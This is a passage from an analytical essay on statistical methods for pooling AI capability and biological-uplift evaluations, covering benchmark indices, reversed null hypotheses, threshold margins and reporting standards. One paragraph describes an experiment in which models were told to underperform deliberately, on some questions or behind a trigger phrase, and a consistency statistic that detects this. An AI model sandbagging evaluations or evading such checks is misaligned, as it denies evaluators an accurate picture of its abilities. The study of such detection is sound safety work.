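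A one-point gain raises the log-odds of success on each benchmark by that benchmark's slope. Its effect on the score therefore depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, and the formula gives the other figures here:

| Change | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| One-point gain, starting from a score of 50% | 52% | 55% |
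| One-point gain, starting from a score of 90% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |
| Probit difference for a five-point gain from 50% | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The last row shows the effect of discrimination again, but the joint fit attributes both probit differences to the same five-point gain.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But this depends on the logistic curve. If an analyst stretched the upper part of the scale and adjusted every benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores would be the same, so the data alone can't show that the points are equal steps. As a rough guide, Epoch AI notes that five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched, which means each point corresponded to a time horizon about 15% longer.

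### SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index

In June 2026, SecureBio announced a public dashboard of its biology results, covering AI models from nine companies over more than three years. The dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which SecureBio calculates with the same method as Epoch's index. It combines scores on several tests relevant to biological risk, on subjects from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines. As on Epoch's index, a one-point gain means a fixed increase in the log-odds of success on each test. How much a point raises scores depends on the slopes of the biology tests, so a point on this index does not equal a point on Epoch's.

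SecureBio runs every AI model in the same configuration. This avoids a source of error that Epoch AI has to accept, because some of its scores come from outside sources that tested different AI models with different software. But an index with fewer tests depends more on each one. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, several of its own tests are private. Outsiders could refit an index from the published scores, but they couldn't check whether particular questions in those tests drive the result.

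Refusals are the larger problem. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, they count against an AI model's score, and some newer AI models rank below older ones in the same family because their developers added safeguards. The index can therefore fall even when ability has risen. Refusals can also distort the scale, as in the invented example, where Y's refusals made a test look harder and raised the estimate for Z. If many AI models refuse the most hazardous test, an AI model that answers it will look more capable than it is.

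### Balance of Benchmarks

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) presents the index closest to probit pooling. The index uses the normal curve, so a benchmark's expected score is Φ(*a*(θ − *b*)). It also addresses the extra influence a benchmark gains by appearing several times.

Lin and Lin use a language model to convert each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers. For each benchmark, they add up its similarity to every benchmark in the collection, counting 1 for itself and nearly 0 for unrelated ones. Each benchmark's weight is one divided by its total. A benchmark unlike any other has a weight of about 1. If a benchmark has four exact copies, each of the five has a total of 5 and a weight of one-fifth, so together they count as one benchmark. Lin and Lin then alternate between fitting the curves and updating the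 ability estimates for six rounds.

Lin and Lin mainly use 5,371 scores that developers reported for 354 AI model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To test prediction, they hid whole families of related benchmarks, fitted the index to the rest and checked how well it ranked the AI models on the hidden ones. For AI models with at least three scores in a selected set of ten benchmarks, using all the remaining benchmarks instead of that set raised the rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. A looser inclusion rule gave a similar gain of 0.036, but this shrank to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant when they removed 38 benchmarks with conflicting test conditions.

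The similarity weights made no detectable difference to prediction. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.840. A simpler model that used straight lines instead of normal curves reached 0.849, so this test provides no evidence that the curve is needed for ranking. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a modest benefit from probits, but they were predicting the scores themselves, which requires more than getting the order right.

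The similarity weights made the rankings more stable. Lin and Lin added four copies of a benchmark, refitted the index and measured how far the AI models moved. The average movement was 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with similarity weights, though in the worst case an AI model still moved 44 places. When only a quarter of the AI models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, similarity weights did slightly worse, with an average movement of 0.76 places compared with 0.68 for equal weights. This happened because four-fifths of the group's weight was assigned to the copies, so an AI model that reported only the original got the remaining fifth. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating similarity only among the benchmarks that each AI model reports, which cut the average movement to 0.15 places.

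This weighting would be useful for dangerous-capability tests, where a developer might run three virology sets and one test of laboratory planning. But benchmarks with similar descriptions don't necessarily have related errors. In a second dataset, Lin and Lin found almost no association between the similarity of benchmarks' descriptions and the correlation of their residuals. The weights control how much each subject counts, but they can't replace the correlations in the variance formula for dependent tests. Balance of Benchmarks also reports its ability estimates without intervals.

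### Is one number enough?

All three indices describe each AI model with a single ability score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explain over 90% of the variation on complete sets of benchmarks. This gives the single score some support, at least for general capability, but tests related to danger look less uniform.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI laboratory Ai2, extends item response theory to several abilities at once, with a separate discrimination for each ability on every question. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 open-weight AI models on 16 benchmarks, without labelling what each benchmark was meant to measure. The fit produced two abilities, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

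One of the benchmarks was WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is often grouped with safety benchmarks because AI models score higher when they don't provide this knowledge. Its scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning and an insignificant 0.21 with safety. Models that reasoned better tended to know more hazardous material, and how much a model knew was only weakly related to its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Averaging WMDP with refusal tests would therefore combine a reversed measure of capability with a measure of behaviour.

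The correlation also suggests that a general index would predict about four-fifths of the differences in hazardous knowledge between these AI models. The remaining fifth could matter most to an assessor, for example if a developer had removed hazardous material from the training data. All the AI models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 cautions that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different abilities.

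Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found even less support for a single safety score. They tested 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks and used the 134 with complete results to study how the scores relate. One factor explained 47% of the variation between AI models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they can't clearly decide between two factors and three. Scores for refusing harmful requests correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful. An AI model that refuses everything scores well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, so its average depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluator includes.

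These benchmarks show the problem with combining ability and willingness to answer, as SecureBio's index does whenever refusals lower a score. Because they measure behaviour, they don't show how many abilities a set of biology tests would need.

No single scale of difficulty can fit both people and AI models, because most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. An extension of the Epoch index, completed in late August 2026, therefore uses four skills: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and older question-answering. It includes nine levels of human test-taker, from average people to committees of experts.

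WMDP's biology and chemistry questions help define the science skill, where AI models have passed every human level. On the biology questions, the best AI model scored 0.875, while the expert level was 0.605. On long tasks, the best AI models were only about level with skilled generalists. A single index would average away this gap between knowing and doing, which is central to judging biological risk.

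Estimating the extra skills requires more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker. The fit settled on one set of skills only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of an AI model tend to improve. Even then, four of ten runs gave different estimates of the human levels, mainly on long tasks.

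### Joint models compared with pooling

Suppose there are enough scores from past AI models to establish each test's difficulty *b* and discrimination *a* on the normal-curve scale. A new AI model's success rate *p* on a test then gives an ability estimate of *b* + probit(*p*)/*a*, with a standard error equal to the probit's standard error divided by *a*. If counting error is the only noise, inverse-variance pooling of these estimates gives almost the same ability as fitting the formula to all the new AI model's scores. The joint approach differs from pooling mainly in that it can also estimate *a* and *b*.

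Estimating ability and test difficulty together requires scores from several AI models. Each test has an unknown difficulty and an unknown discrimination, so four tests have eight unknowns, and each AI model adds an unknown ability. Fixing the scale removes two unknowns. One AI model that took all four tests therefore gives four scores for seven unknowns. Three AI models give twelve scores for nine unknowns, which leaves very little for checking the fit.

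| | Joint model | Probit pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Many AI models on overlapping tests | A few results for one AI model, each with a comparison |
| Unequal difficulty | Estimates difficulty and discrimination | Difficulty cancels within a comparison, but discrimination doesn't |
| Uncertainty | In Epoch's version, learned from how far scores scatter around each benchmark's curve | Calculated from the number of attempts, plus between-test variance if there are enough tests |
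| Meaning of the result | Position relative to other AI models | Difference in success on stated tasks |

Epoch's fit doesn't use the number of questions, so a benchmark with 60 questions counts as much as one with 322 if scores scatter equally around both curves. But the scatter includes differences in software and test conditions, which a standard error based on question counts leaves out. A joint model can also fail to account for errors shared across benchmarks. For example, an AI model that is unusually good at coding will score higher than predicted on every coding benchmark, but a single-ability fit treats those errors as independent.

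Question-level data, unlike pooled totals, can also show whether an AI model's answers are consistent with a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed some models to be as cautious as possible because they were under evaluation. In some runs, the instruction applied only to one category of question or only when a trigger phrase appeared. A standard statistic flagged the inconsistent answers in 90% and 97% of these two kinds of run, with a false alarm rate of 10%. When the models were cautious on every question, it flagged only 35% of runs, because the answers looked like those of an ordinary model with a different ability. A model that had learned to evade the check would probably be harder to catch.

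Neither scale measures danger directly. NTI (2026), a nonprofit working on nuclear and biological threats, points out that tests of AI models, safeguards and human uplift support different conclusions, and that none of them measures biological risk itself. An analyst can still convert a probit difference from uplift trials into a success rate with AI, but can convert an index value only into expected scores on the tests in the index. Adding human test-takers shows how AI models compare with people on those tests, but not how much the models help people.

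A joint model is therefore better for judging whether a new AI model is more capable than its predecessors, when dozens of models have taken overlapping question sets under similar conditions. Pooling is better for a handful of uplift trials of a single AI model, when the size of the effect matters. Hong and colleagues' pooled model lies between the two, and it works only because the same people attempted all five tasks.

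A developer with a new AI model, four established question sets and one uplift trial could use both methods. The developer would use the question sets to place the AI model on an existing index, using difficulties and discriminations estimated from earlier AI models, and would calculate a separate probit difference from the trial.

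## What a pooled result says about a capability threshold

A developer who has pooled several uplift trials still has to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Finding no significant uplift doesn't settle this, because a trial that is too small, or too hard for its participants, as Hong and colleagues' was, will probably find none regardless of what the model can do. If developers could count such results as evidence of safety, they would have an incentive to run small trials.

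AI companies had published few human uplift trials by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven companies, lists only one, by Anthropic, with groups of 8 to 10 people. Suppose ten people per group attempt a task and half of each group succeed. The estimated uplift is zero, but its standard error is 0.56 probit units. An uplift of 0.9, enough to raise a success rate from 50% to 82%, would still be compatible with the data at the one-sided 5% level.

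*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports results consistent with uplift, but the study had too few participants to measure the size of the effect. The paper argues that such studies cannot rely on traditional statistical significance and should also use qualitative observations. That is reasonable, and an assessor can also fix part of the problem by changing the assumptions of the significance test.

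### Reversing the null hypothesis

The assessor first chooses a margin, the smallest uplift that would be a serious concern. The null hypothesis is now that the true uplift is at or above this margin, and the data have to reject it before anyone calls the model safe in this respect. The test statistic is

*z* = (pooled difference − margin) / standard error

For the three invented trials, with a pooled difference of 0.44 and a standard error of 0.17, two possible margins give different answers:

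| Margin | What it would do to a 10% success rate | *z* (invented data) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Raise it to 22% | −0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | Raise it to 32% | −2.12 | 0.02 |

We can reject an uplift of 0.8 but not one of 0.5. We can also reject an uplift of zero, so the model probably helps, but it is unclear how much. The smallest margin we can reject at the 5% level is 0.72, the pooled difference plus 1.645 standard errors.

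With the null reversed, the 5% error rate limits the chance of clearing a model whose uplift is exactly at the margin. A small trial now makes it harder for the developer to clear a model, because a wide interval rarely excludes the margin. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends the related procedure of equivalence testing, which checks whether an effect lies between a lower and an upper bound. A danger assessment needs only the upper bound.

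One of Anthropic's thresholds shows how much the choice of null hypothesis can matter. In 2025, the company used a data-cleaning task to test whether it could rule out an ability to do software work that takes people two to eight hours. The threshold was a success rate of 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded it with 8 successes in 29 attempts. If it had succeeded only 5 times, its rate of 17% would have been below the threshold, but a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would do that badly or worse 46% of the time. To reject a true rate of 20% at the 5% level, Anthropic would have needed no more than one success.

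The rejection of 0.8 in the invented data is fragile too. It depends on the trials being independent and sharing one true effect. If their results are correlated at 0.5, the p-value rises to about 0.07, and with the modified Hartung-Knapp method it rises to 0.08. The test also concerns the average uplift. When the trials are tested separately, only Trial B rejects a margin of 0.8 (p = 0.04), while Trials A and C give p-values of 0.15 and 0.20.

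Clearing a model this way can take a lot of people. With success rates near 50%, a trial needs about 136 people per group for a 95% chance of rejecting a margin of 0.5 if the true uplift is zero, and roughly 850 per group if the true uplift is 0.3.

Researchers disagree about which mistake the statistics should guard against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for novel claims about AI's impact, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* prioritizes avoiding false negatives, and recommends the ordinary 0.05 level with enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of safety concern. For a danger assessment, this second approach seems right if the null hypothesis is no uplift. But the stricter level makes sense for the reversed null,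 where the novel claim is that a model is safe. At 0.005, the invented data would not reject the reversed null even with a margin of 0.8.

### Who sets the margin

At present developers set the thresholds themselves, often without a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for defining two thresholds by "material uplift" over publicly available tools without saying how much uplift is material. Also, if those tools include rival AI models, every developer could report a small uplift even though the models together had made an attack much easier.

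The company that sets a threshold usually also tests the model and decides what to do about the result. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic maps capability thresholds to safeguards for the whole industry and lists its own plans separately. It had previously committed to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and it explains the change by saying that the overall risk depends on all developers. That may be a fair argument about safeguards, but it doesn't justify choosing a larger margin for uplift.

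Margins can also be stated in different units, and converting one to probits requires knowing what share of people succeed without AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold increase in performance as an example of an effect large enough for concern. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people with science degrees who can complete a difficult virology procedure.

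| Success rate without AI | Probit margin for 10 more points | Probit margin for a fivefold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 1.28 |

The invented data rule out any increase above 0.72 on the probit scale. Whether that excludes a 10-percentage-point increase or a fivefold increase in the success rate depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 1% do, the data rule out the 10-point increase but not the fivefold one, and if 10% do, the reverse is true. An assessor who chose one of these increases as the margin after seeing the data could therefore get either verdict.

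Setting two margins in advance may help. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues for warning levels triggered by partial evidence, so that uncertainty leads towards caution and motivated reasoning has less room. In the invented example, rejecting 0.8 but not 0.5 could trigger some, but not all, of the extra safeguards.

Anthropic has already acted on a reversed burden of proof, though without a numerical margin. Ho and Berg (2025) recount in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action". The company had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule that out.

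### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Even a precise average can be the wrong summary. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps with independent success rates of 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% and 5%. The mean of their probits is 0.70, which converts back to a success rate of 76%, but the whole chain succeeds only 0.9⁴ × 0.05 = 3.3% of the time.

Averaging uplift across the steps can mislead even more, because the mean can be higher in the less dangerous case. If AI help adds 0.6 probit units to each of the four easy steps and nothing to the hard one, the mean uplift is 0.48, but the chain's success rate rises only from 3.3% to 4.4%. If AI help instead adds 0.6 to the hard step alone, the mean uplift is a quarter as large, at 0.12, but the success rate rises to 9.7%.

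Now suppose that there are five alternative routes, and an attacker needs only one to work. One succeeds 60% of the time and the others 5%. The mean probit converts to 10%, but an attacker who tries every route succeeds 67% of the time, assuming the routes are independent. Here is what several rules would give for both invented cases:

| Rule | Five necessary steps | Five alternative routes |
|---|---|---|
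| Mean probit, converted back | 76% | 10% |
| Minimum | 5% | 5% |
| Maximum | 90% | 60% |
| Product of the success rates | 3.3% | 0.0004% |
| One minus the product of the failure rates | 99.99% | 67% |

When an attacker must complete every step in a chain, the probability of success is the product of the steps' success rates. When any one of several routes is enough, it is one minus the product of the routes' failure rates. Both formulas assume independence, which is doubtful when the same person attempts everything. Using the lowest success rate for the chain and the highest for the routes is cruder but safer, because a chain can never succeed more often than its weakest step, and an attacker who tries every route can never succeed less often than the best route allows.

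These limits apply to true success rates. The lowest or highest of several noisy results also partly reflects luck, as does the best of several snapshots. The same problem affects the reversed test. If one blocked step is enough to clear a model, an assessor who tests five steps at the 5% level has up to a 23% chance of wrongly finding at least one blocked, assuming the tests are independent. Testing each step at the 1% level keeps that chance below 5%. With alternative routes, the assessor has to show that every route is below its margin, so testing each at the 5% level is strict enough.

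If the attacker can tell when the step with a 5% success rate has failed and can try it up to 20 times, the chance of getting through it rises to 64%. An assessor who multiplies success rates from single attempts would then greatly underestimate the risk.

The assessor also needs to know that the tested step is necessary. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure on a test task supports a claim of safety only if nobody can do the dangerous task without that skill. If there is a way to do it without the skill that the evaluators did not foresee, the argument fails. Testing more participants reduces the standard error but does not reveal such a route.

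### Irregular's capability levels

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes one way to handle difficulty and alternative routes without averaging. Evaluators sort their tasks into levels of difficulty, run each task several times, and plot the success rate at each level, which normally falls as the tasks get harder. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate chosen beforehand, such as 10%.

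Suppose a model succeeds on 98%, 85%, 40%, 12% and 2% of attempts at levels 1 to 5. If we connect these points with straight lines, the success rate falls to 50% at level 2.8 and to 10% at level 4.2. The 10% cutoff suits a danger assessment because an attacker may need only an occasional success, but it also makes the result sensitive to luck. In 20 independent attempts at level 4, this model has a 29% chance of succeeding at most once, in which case the evaluators would place it below that level.

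Irregular then compares the capability levels with threat models, descriptions of how an attack could happen. An attack may be possible with any of several combinations of skills, each with its own minimum requirements. A model poses the risk of that attack if it meets every requirement in at least one combination.

A pooled probit score contains too little information to show whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Evaluators need a success rate at each difficulty level, difficulty ratings that mean the same thing across tasks, and a cutoff. They also need threat models, which Irregular's method does not include. Irregular says each organisation should tailor these to its own priorities. Pooling could still be useful within a difficulty level, for example to combine two sets of equally hard tasks that test the same skill.

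### GovAI's risk estimates

Righetti's report, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), goes further and estimates how likely an attack is. It covers one scenario, where one to five people engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with suitable education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also avoid being stopped, the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow.

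For people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, Righetti puts laboratory success at about 1% without further AI help. The AI scenario raises this to 11%, and it also assumes that AI helps people produce attack plans that an expert panel finds satisfactory. The results, with 90% ranges, are:

| | Baseline | With both kinds of AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out the work | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
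| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, in which the median annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they were reviewing Righetti's work and had no record of such attacks to check it against.

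This justifies a margin better than a developer's sense of what is "material" does, because a reader can see how much harm a given uplift would imply. Righetti defines each capability threshold by a single test for simplicity but notes that evaluators could use several in practice. They could therefore use a pooled uplift estimate to calculate the laboratory success rate. From a starting rate of 1%, the invented probit difference of 0.44 would raise the success rate to 3%, with an interval from 1.3% to 6%. But the invented trials had unaided success rates of 20% to 50%, and nobody knows whether the same difference holds on a task that almost everyone fails.

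The other five quantities must come from other sources, such as case studies, population data and expert judgement. Righetti rates the quality of the evidence on laboratory success as low and thinks uplift trials could improve it. The evidence on how many people would try, and on whether an attack would spread, is also weak, but uplift trials can't provide better evidence on either. The upper end of the range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help is about 85 times the lower end, and pooling can reduce only part of that uncertainty.

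The length of the trials also matters. Righetti estimates that of the attackers willing to work for a month, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Help that is useful only after a year of practice would therefore benefit few of them. An average of results from trials that lasted a day, eight weeks and a year would not correspond to any quantity in the model.

### Tests as lower bounds

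Both methods start from what a model did in tests. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that such results can only set lower bounds on a model's capabilities. A success proves the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure may mean the evaluators used poor prompts or tools, and there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it can be. In their example, a 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. Other researchers then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% in single attempts and all of them with several attempts.

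This argument still applies to pooled results, because pooling leaves a shared bias such as weak elicitation unchanged. In the invented data, the upper limit is 0.72 and the margin is 0.8, so the data would no longer reject that margin if better elicitation would have raised the uplift by 0.08. By comparison, the improvement from 5% to 71% is 2.2 probit units.

Pooling can weaken a lower bound on a model's capability. Averaging the probits of 5% and 71% gives a success rate of 29%, although the model reached 71% in one setup. When two setups test the same ability, the better result is more informative, and the weaker one should not lower the estimate.

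The best score is not always the right one to use. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of difficult biology questions. Counting only the best of 30 answers to each question raised the score to 0.81. Anthropic considered the average more faithful because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right.

The lower-bound argument is also weaker for uplift than for ability, because a probit difference can be too high or too low. Weak elicitation lowers the AI group's success rate and makes uplift look smaller than it is, but poor motivation or too little time can lower the comparison group's rate and make uplift look larger.

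Barnett and Thiergart allow one partial exception for misuse, where evaluators only need to get more out of a model than attackers could, rather than find its absolute limit. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version that doesn't refuse and the ability to train it further. They could then in principle defend an upper limit on what a novice could achieve with the model, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests are good enough. Evaluators lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. A pooled result below the margin therefore needs a separate argument that the evaluators got more out of the model than attackers would.

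### Missing details and selective publication

Outsiders can judge that argument, or redo the pooling, only if developers publish enough detail. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting chemical and biological question sets and similar tests. The criteria cover how evaluators built and graded a test, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and people scored, and what the developer concluded. They apply only to the reporting, so a developer can meet all of them with a bad test by describing it well.

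Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were only partly met, and the remaining 7 were not met by any. The comparison covers only three reports, all written before STREAM existed, and the researchers have the impression that reporting has been getting more detailed.

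Several of the gaps concern information that pooling needs:

| Information | Why pooling needs it | What Reed and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | To calculate standard errors | Sometimes missing, though developers could copy it from the original papers |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | To set weights and avoid counting repeated runs as new evidence | Google gave intervals for the virology question set, and the other two did not |
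| Human baseline | To calculate a probit difference | OpenAI and Anthropic gave one for that question set, and Google did not |
| Elicitation | To judge whether results are comparable and how far they may understate ability | No report gave full details |

Each report lacked either the intervals or the baseline for the virology questions. Copying a baseline from another source can be risky because the answer format may differ. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended all-or-nothing format, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The probit difference between the models is zero in the first format and 0.23 in the second.

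A report can comply fully with STREAM and still omit the results for each question, which an analyst needs to estimate how strongly two tests are correlated. STREAM also excludes uplift trials, whose results are best suited to probit pooling. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides 33 guidelines for those trials, including that researchers share their data and code and then have someone independent check them.

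Good reporting of the published tests doesn't help if others stay unpublished. In most fields, people worry that researchers publish only significant effects, which makes a pooled effect too large. A developer that wants to release a model has the opposite incentive. Suppose the true uplift is 0.5, each trial has a standard error of 0.28, and developers publish only the trials without significant uplift on a one-sided 5% test. The published trials will average about 0.25. An analyst who pools four of them will wrongly conclude that the uplift is below the 0.5 margin more than half the time, instead of 5% of the time. No source shows that developers hide trials in this way, but outsiders currently have few ways to check.

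Independent checks would help, but developers don't always seek them. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic gave outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to test for some other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological abilities. The reviewers find this highly concerning.

Registering trials in advance would show which results are missing, as long as the register also records whether each trial's results were published. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that government AI institutes keep a secure register of uplift trials, with restricted access so that sensitive methods don't leak. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they recorded this beforehand. None of the three reports from spring 2025 did so concretely.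 A developer that plans to pool its results could meet this requirement by registering the list of trials, the weights and the margin before testing.
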